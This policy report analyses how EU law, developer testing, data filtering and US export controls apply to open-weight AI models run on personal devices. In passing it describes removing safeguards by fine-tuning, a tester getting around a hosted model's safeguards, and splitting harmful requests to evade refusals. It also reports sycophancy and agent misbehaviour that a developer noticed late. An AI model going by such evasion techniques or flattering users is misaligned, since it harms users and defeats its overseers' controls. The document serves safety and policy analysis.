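| Assess and reduce systemic risks | It can change the training, or delay or cancel the release | It can publish a safer version, which users may ignore |
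| Track, document and report serious incidents | It can report those that happen in its own tests | It depends on users, victims, researchers and the press |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | It can guard the weights against theft | The weights are no longer secret |

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's list of critical safety incidents. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights, though theft is of little concern once anyone may download them.

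The European duty is also stricter because the provider must "keep track of" incidents rather than wait to hear about them. A developer with no logs still has to rely on press coverage and the messages it receives, but the Commission could penalise a developer that monitored neither, even without showing that it knew of a particular incident.

Developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives more detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice* sets out two of the code's reporting deadlines: two days if a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to ALLAI's *GPAI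 COP Policy Analysis* (2025), reasonable suspicion that the model caused the infrastructure disruption is enough to require a report, so a developer can't wait for proof before reporting.

The Code has no lighter regime for open-weight models with systemic risk. Before placing such a model on the market, signatories must send a report on its risks and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. They must also choose safeguards that suit how they distribute the model and that withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, which is harder to achieve for published weights than for hosted ones. The main concession is that the security commitment to protect the weights ends when a signatory makes them available for download, and does not apply to a model less capable than one that people can already download.

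Separate incident rules cover high-risk systems, whatever the size of the model inside them. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Deployers must tell the provider about serious incidents and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If a recruitment agency in Milan runs the downloaded model on its own computers to rank job applicants, the logs are on its machines, so the duty to keep them moves to the agency, which authorities can find far more easily than a student.

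It is less clear who the provider is. Slaughter and May explain that someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, but they think it is unclear whether merely using the system for a new purpose is enough. They also see "a degree of legal fiction" in giving a user duties that require knowledge of a system someone else built. An agency with open weights can at least test the model thoroughly, but it still won't know how the developer trained it. The question is not yet urgent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

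### Marking output when the user controls the software

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones had until 2 December. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50.

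The French app maker can comply without a server. Its app can attach signed metadata to an image, or add a watermark, offline on the phone. Text is harder to mark. Statistical watermarking is applied as the model generates the text. At each step the model gives probabilities for the next token, and the program that picks one slightly favours tokens selected by a secret key. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key finds more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce. The technique works poorly on short passages and can fail after heavy editing. An app that runs offline must also store its keys on the user's device, where they are harder to keep secret than on a company's server.

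In the student's case, there may be nobody required to mark the output as AI-generated. Article 50(2) binds the providers of systems but not those of models, which Slaughter and May call "an odd quirk". The American company published a model in the form of weights, the llama.cpp developers published a program that contains no model, and the student combined the two for private use. A court could perhaps treat a company as a system provider if its program offers a menu of models and downloads the one a user picks, but it would be less likely to do so for a tool that only runs weights. Even if the developers of an open-source program added a watermark, users could edit the program or choose another.

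The Commission encourages model developers to build in the marking of AI-generated output themselves. A developer can do this reliably when it hosts the model, because it also controls the program that picks the tokens. Anthropic has chosen to watermark text from its models worldwide. For a downloaded model, the developer would have to train the mark into the weights, and later fine-tuning might weaken the mark.

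The loss for text may be smaller than it seems, because the Commission has exempted passages of 200 tokens or fewer. The Twitter posts in Puri's simulation were shorter than that, so a hosted service wouldn't have had to mark them either. Marking matters more for images, where it is more practical and fakes do more obvious damage. Since 2 December, the EU has also banned tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

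### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

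The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave older generative AI systems extra months to start marking their output. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and where the EU was affected. Both companies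 have records they can check, but the developer of a downloaded model could only guess how many incidents had happened.

The AI Office is also small for the job, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These could be especially useful for downloaded models, since the developer may know no more about them than anyone else.

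Open weights make evaluation easier because the Commission and its outside experts can test a published model without the provider's cooperation or a formal decision.

The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act, but they have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft, all of which have released open-weight models, as well as Amazon and Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, the company behind Muse Glimmer, refused to sign, and neither Alibaba (Qwen) nor Moonshot (Kimi) is on the list.

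A separate code covers the marking of AI output. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the new rules, counts about 190 signatories, including Meta but no Chinese developers of large models.

### How much of the Act reaches the laptop

One can argue that the Act remains almost fully effective when models run on users' devices. Its main trigger is a model's release, which a company can't hide if it wants anyone to use the model. The provider is identifiable and usually has turnover on which a fine can be based. The duties that prevent the most harm, testing and risk assessment, come before publication, and the Commission can check them by testing the published weights. On this view, monitoring was always a secondary protection, and the EU loses little when it is no longer possible.

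The opposing argument starts from the Commission's description of a model's lifecycle, which includes its use. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks continuously throughout that lifecycle. For a copy running on a laptop, the provider can do this only until release, and afterwards can only try to learn from news reports. The power to order a recall is similarly ineffective, because it does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

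The first argument is stronger for large open-weight models, provided that the Commission takes the second seriously when it judges a release. A developer that can't correct its mistakes after release has reason to leave a wider margin of safety before it. The Commission has a legal basis for insisting on this, because measures under Article 55 must be effective and proportionate to the risk, and a risk that nobody can later reduce justifies stricter measures. It could expect the developer of a downloadable model to test altered versions and withhold the weights if the results were bad, while letting a hosted provider rely partly on monitoring. The Commission would then be treating the two kinds of release differently because their risks differ, not to penalize openness.

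The argument about timing hardly matters for the model in Turin. With ordinary training text, the model stays at 27% of the threshold, and no safety duty under Article 53 or 55 applies to it before or after release. As small models improve, more of the capability that the EU regulates in hosted models will reach laptops through models like this one. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks to it, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Lowering the threshold below 2.7 × 10^24 would cover many harmless models along with the few that are not. A benchmark for specific dangerous abilities would be more precise and would remove developers' incentive to be vague about how much synthetic text they used in training.

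## Testing before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for the two gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and notes that the larger gpt-oss model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

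A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it loses control of the model at release. If testing before release were good enough, being unable to monitor the model afterwards might matter much less.

### What OpenAI released

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their sizes as 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion weights. Like Muse Spark Open, both use only some of their weights for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller one.

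The larger model stores most of its weights at about 4 bits each, so it fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) recommends it for on-device use. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it could not add protections or "revoke access" after release.

### Testing the worst case

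Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. One of their tests consisted of long questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version that OpenAI had trained to comply scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

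For the study, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release them. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

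They wanted to know how dangerous the altered model was in absolute terms, and how much risk it added beyond the models people could already download. To assess the absolute risk, they compared it with OpenAI's hosted o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. To assess the added risk, they compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

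| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | One point better on one of the four main tests, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| With open-weight models | Generally the most capable, mostly by small margins | Not tested |
| With human experts | Worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline, but every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it got hints |

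The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. The model wasted time, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches, all general weaknesses as an agent. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention, but an attacker looking for flaws in open-source code on a private computer could keep trying unnoticed.

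OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company also judged that release would add little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, and these findings contributed to its decision to publish. Three outside parties reviewed the method at OpenAI's request and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

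The study probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training. It may understate the absolute risk, because the researchers had limited training data, used simple tools and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A well-funded attacker might have got more out of the model.

The EU AI Act probably did not require this testing, although the release came three days after its duties for general-purpose models began. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so even at full speed the total would be 7.6 × 10^24 operations, about three-quarters of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Private synthetic training text could have raised the total, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of this text it used.

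### What developers have done since

Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025 and found tests of altered versions only for gpt-oss. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned releasing a model in stages. Developers may have done more than they reported. Meta also reported no tests of altered versions of Muse Glimmer.

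Thinking Machines, an American company, ran a worst-case study before releasing its Inkling models in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that four outside organisations also tested Inkling for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company held back the weights of the smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had tested them. Inkling-Small has 276 billion weights, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* puts the larger model at about a trillion, so neither is meant for an ordinary laptop.

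The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and the company published the weights only after further safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A year earlier, Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for.

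Staged release lets a developer watch how people use a hosted version of the model before it releases the weights and loses control of them. If something goes wrong, it can cancel the release. But early users know the company can see what they do, so those with the most to hide have a reason to wait for the weights.

OpenAI's reassuring cybersecurity results also date from 2025. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. A developer whose open-weight model approached that ability could not rely on the reasoning OpenAI used to clear gpt-oss for release.

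### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous by leaving text on hazardous subjects out of the training data. The model then has much less information on those subjects to reveal, whereas training it to refuse leaves the information in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data and others on data without text related to biological threats. To avoid creating a hazard, they measured fairly harmless knowledge associated with such threats.

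Their filter works in two stages. A program checks each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and sends any document with at least two of them to a small AI classifier, which judges whether the content is a concern. More than 90% of documents pass the first check, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the first check had flagged, which was 8 to 9% of the total.

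On the harder of two knowledge tests, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on subjects outside biology did not noticeably fall. The researchers then trained them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken those safeguards unintentionally.

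O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the original training, is not much in absolute terms. By the European Commission's rule of thumb, someone would have to use about 600 times as much computation to count as the provider of the modified model. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The research dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

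Filtering leaves a large gap because a model can still use information it did not learn in training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An additional safeguard made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences the researchers tried withstood both further training and supplied text. Someone running a model on a laptop can give it any paper they have saved, and no provider can check what they supply.

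O'Brien and colleagues reply that when such information is easy to find, people can read it without a model's help. That limits the danger, but a novice may not know which paper to look for or understand what it means. Human experts search better than novices, but Casper and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether large models with expert knowledge also search better than those without it. If they do, filtering would still make a model with web access less useful to an attacker.

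How thoroughly a developer filters training data also matters. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. It could still learn from the data that remained, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got a much stronger effect by removing nearly everything on the subject.

Deleting whole documents from training data also removes harmless passages, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens instead. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and actively suppressed medical knowledge while training models on filtered data. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The trade-off between this resistance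 and the loss of other knowledge was better in larger models, which is encouraging because many phone and laptop models have several billion weights. But Glarou and Jaggi tested the method on medicine, a subject many people want a local model to know.

Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from relatively few documents. It is less promising for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. It would do little to prevent fraud, because any model that can write an ordinary business letter can also write a fake invoice.

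### Why tests at release cannot replace monitoring

The argument for relying on release-stage duties is that they deal with the worst dangers before anyone gets hurt. Monitoring often catches misuse only after it has begun, and OpenAI took weeks to notice some of its own agents' misbehaviour even though it had full records.

Testing before release works for dangers that the developer can foresee and that are already present in the weights. It protects against catastrophic biological misuse better than reading logs does, because even one success would be unacceptable. But it informs a single decision, whether to release the model, and that decision applies to everybody. A developer might hold back a model that could help a novice make a weapon, but probably not one that writes persuasive emails. A hosted provider can let millions of people write such emails and close the accounts of those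 who use them for fraud.

In OpenAI's own tests on difficult requests for help with non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 69% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b and the hosted o4-mini each did so 66% of the time, leaving about a third of answers for monitoring to catch. The three models are about equally safe by this measure, but when o4-mini gives an unsafe answer, OpenAI can still notice the user and cut off access. OpenAI advised companies using gpt-oss that they might need to add safeguards to match its hosted products, but that advice doesn't help when the person running the model is the one misusing it.

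Tests also become outdated as tools improve. The gpt-oss researchers gave their model a web browser and a terminal, and warned that better tools could improve its performance. Someone can connect the same weights to new software years later. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's tools or abilities change materially, and a developer can run these on its own copy. But if the results are bad, Tse and colleagues can only suggest steps for others to take, such as improving defences.

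Release tests also don't catch every accident. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's flattery from outside testers after the update, and a local model could have a similar fault that nobody had thought to test for. Many apps may also share one open-weight model and its flaws, and a correction then helps an app's users only if the app's maker installs it.

Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones. If fraudsters begin using a new technique on a hosted service, banks could prepare for its use with local models too. This depends on hosted providers continuing to monitor for abuse and sharing what they learn, and it would miss techniques used only by people who avoid hosted services.

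### Measuring the added risk

Defenders of open release reply, as Meta did for Glimmer, that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of models people can already download. If an equally capable model is available, they argue, withholding another denies researchers and businesses its benefits without depriving attackers of any capability.

The result can depend on the choice of baseline, however. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. It concluded that these newer models were so capable that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. The estimate of added risk fell because other companies had released better models.

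Hosted models make a poor baseline for marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues used o3 partly as a stand-in for what an attacker could obtain by tricking a hosted model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. But the provider may notice such attempts, and it can withdraw the model. An open-weight model that matches a hosted one in ability can still add risk because it offers that ability without supervision. Open-weight models with equal scores can also differ from one another. Thinking Machines described finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use.

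Small increases also add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, experts consider 80 unacceptable, and each developer may release a model up to 3 points better than the best one available. The seventh release could reach 81, which a fixed limit at 80 would prevent. Wallace and colleagues warn of this cumulative effect and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

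Such a limit works only if every capable developer follows it. Once one company publishes a model that scores 81, the others can correctly say that a second would add little risk, and no regulator can restore the old baseline by recalling the first. The marginal-risk argument is therefore most convincing for models well below the limit, such as most that run on laptops today. Near the limit, it gives each developer a reason to publish just after another has, so the first release to cross the limit matters far more than later ones.

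## US export rules for weights, hosted models and consumer chips

A developer that tests a model before release also decides for itself how to act on the results. Export law can give a government part of that decision by requiring a licence before a product goes abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on most civilian technology under the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California also counts as an export to the engineer's home country.

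The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied US export rules to model weights, the use of hosted models, and chips. It has not restricted weights that a developer has published, and its chip rules are based on a measure that matters little on a home computer.

### The Diffusion rule and open weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later adopted in SB 53. BIS would normally refuse the licence, except for 18 close partners such as Japan and Germany. Its main reason was that nobody can recall weights, so a terrorist group that obtained them once could permanently use everything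 the model can do.

The rule put no new limits on using a model through an endpoint. BIS saw hosting as the safe way to sell AI abroad, since a customer in Brazil could use the model while its weights stayed in a guarded data centre.

Published weights needed no licence either. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights, including their use by small research groups and translation companies, outweighed the risks. In a 2024 report, NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had advised the government to monitor open-weight models and compare the evidence with set thresholds before changing its approach.

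A company would therefore have needed a licence to send controlled weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download. This gap was probably tolerable at the time, because few companies would give away such an expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence.

BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. This wrote into law the marginal-risk argument that Meta and OpenAI used for their own releases. Each stronger open-weight release would have lifted the licence requirement from more closed models.

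Anyone could also fine-tune published weights and export the result freely if the fine-tuning stayed within a limit. That limit was at least 2 × 10^25 operations, more than seven times the computation needed to train the 30-billion-weight model in the EU example. As with SB 53, the main threshold was far above the computation used to train most home models, so the rule would have covered few of them even without the exemption for published weights.

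The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. In August 2026, an unofficial copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile still contained the rule's instructions on national chip quotas.

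### Published files and the exception for guns

The export regulations already exclude nearly every kind of published technology and software, so BIS did not need to create an exemption for open weights. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the official online text, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as by posting it on a public website.

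Muse Glimmer clearly falls outside export law because its Apache licence lets anyone redistribute it. It is less clear whether the law covers weights whose licence forbids redistribution or limits downloads to approved researchers. A developer that adds such conditions for safety may therefore bring its model under export rules that would not have applied without them.

The exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software is still subject to the regulations unless its source code meets certain conditions. The other exception, for files used to make guns, is a closer precedent for model weights.

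People with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine can make gun parts from a file. The State Department used to control these files under its rules for weapons. A 2020 rule moved many of them to BIS. BIS's exclusion for published material would have let anyone post the files online, so the government wrote an exception for them at the same time. A court blocked the change for gun files until the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. From 26 May 2021, the exclusion no longer covered gun files posted online (International Trade Insights, *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms*, 2021; Federal Register notice, 2021).

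The exception covers only electronic files for producing a gun, or its frame or receiver, that are "ready for insertion" into a machine. A published book on gunsmithing is still free of export control, because a reader would have to understand it and make the gun.

Model weights are more like the gun file than the book, because a person only has to load them into llama.cpp for the computer to run the model. BIS could add a similar exception for the weights of models that exceed some limit, and it could act quickly. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it maintained that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, lets it impose controls without first proposing them for public comment.

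The comparison with gun files is limited because a language model has many uses, so BIS would need tests to decide which weights to cover. Officials can identify a gun file, which has only one use, by looking at it. The exception also mainly restricts people who post files from the United States. Anyone who already has a gun file can keep using it, and the same would be true of a model.

### The order to Anthropic

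On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

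The government acted after a tester found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

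Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public comment. The department has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the regulations allow BIS to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second power could justify a ban that also covered Canadian civilians.

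The bigger legal problem was that customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on weights, on dangerous outputs and on access to the running model. A control on weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people who might fix the flaw, but not to its ordinary customers. To cut off customers, Commerce had to treat use of the model as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies had relied on that advice. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests many members thought it lacked that power.

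An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The Center for American Progress has criticised this kind of control as a licensing system run by the president without a framework from Congress.

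### Whether the order could have worked on downloaded weights

The order could cut off customers' access to the model because Anthropic ran every copy they used. If the tester had found the same flaw in a model that people had been downloading for a week, Commerce would have had difficulty at each stage.

BIS would have lacked jurisdiction, because its power over military intelligence risks applies only to items subject to the regulations, and published weights are not. It would first have had to write an exception like the one for gun files. Its power over emerging technologies might have allowed this, and an interim rule could have taken effect within days, but by then many more people would have had copies of the weights.

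A letter also binds only the company that receives it. Commerce could have written to the developer and to Hugging Face, and both would probably have removed the files. It would also have had to find and write to every other site that offered them, and sites outside the United States might have ignored the letters. The person in Leeds with a copy on a laptop would not have been sent a letter.

Existing copies would have kept working. The later exemption for trusted partners would have been meaningless, because Commerce could not have restored access only to them when other users had never lost it.

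Companies that host the model are an exception. Commerce could order American hosts to cut off foreign customers if its view of remote access is correct. That would matter for a model too large to run in most homes but would change little for Muse Glimmer.

The order could have worked before publication, while the developer held the only copies. Export rules clearly cover some transfers at that stage, such as sending controlled weights to a foreign partner for testing. Whether they let Commerce forbid publication is less clear, since publishing would take the weights outside the regulations. The Diffusion rule was written on the assumption that a developer could publish without a licence. If Commerce does have the power to forbid publication, a staged release like Z.AI's, with a hosted trial before the download, would give the department time to act.

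The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences. If the June order was an overreaction, customers lost two models for less than three weeks. A government that wrongly allowed a dangerous download could not correct the mistake. This is a good reason to decide early about open weights, but it also tempts officials to refuse whenever they are unsure.

### What the chip rules measure

Since October 2022 BIS has also restricted exports of advanced chips, mainly to slow China's development of military AI. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates from a chip's maximum speed:

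TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can perform about 660 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 660 × 8 = 5,280. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so 330 × 16 also gives 5,280. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

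BIS places a chip in its most restricted category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test prevents buyers from getting around the limit with many small, efficient chips. A second category, 3A090.b, covers less powerful chips:

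- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall under the rules only if their total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. The RTX 4090 meets that threshold, but under an exception that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in 2023, a seller can sometimes notify BIS of an export instead of applying for a full licence.

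The latest chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It keeps the 3A090.a category but changes where and for whom exporters need licences. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores the licence requirements that applied to three groups of countries, including China, before the Diffusion rule. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

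After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D. The table compares both cards with the M3 Ultra, a 2025 chip for Apple's desktop computers. Apple does not publish a TPP, so the M3 Ultra figure is a generous estimate based on about 28 trillion 32-bit operations per second for graphics plus 36 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the chip's separate AI circuits.

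| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D | Apple M3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 5,280 | about 4,700 | at most about 1,500 |
| Reaches the 4,800 threshold? | Yes | No | No |
| Memory | 24 GB | 24 GB | up to 512 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB per second | 1,008 GB per second | 819 GB per second |
| Maximum speed for the 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer | 60 tokens per second | 60 tokens per second | 49 tokens per second |

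Nvidia got under the export threshold by cutting about a tenth of the RTX 4090's computing power, while keeping all of its memory and bandwidth. For a person chatting with a local model, the version that can be exported is about as good as the restricted one. The Apple chip has less than a third of the RTX 4090's TPP but can run much larger models. At 4.5 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open would take up about 460 gigabytes, which would just fit in one Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory but would need 20 RTX 4090s.

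TPP is a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for local inference because a home computer serves only one person. Glimmer performs about two operations per token for each of its 30 billion weights. At 60 tokens per second, that is 3.6 trillion operations per second, or about 0.5 per cent of what the RTX 4090 can do. The rest of the card's arithmetic capacity goes unused while it reads weights from memory.

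A data-centre server can answer 100 people at once, with each reading of the weights serving all of them. The same card would then need 360 trillion operations per second, more than half its maximum, so arithmetic begins to limit how many people it can serve. Training also processes many tokens together. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of what BIS wants to restrict, and the exclusion of a desktop Mac is not an oversight.

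In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind used in data-centre chips, but gaming cards and Macs use other types. A limit on ordinary memory and bandwidth would cover good laptops and workstations, and Puri's hardware estimates suggest that a limit low enough to stop small-scale misuse would also restrict legitimate research. Export rules would still not apply to cards sold within the US or to the millions of machines that people already own.

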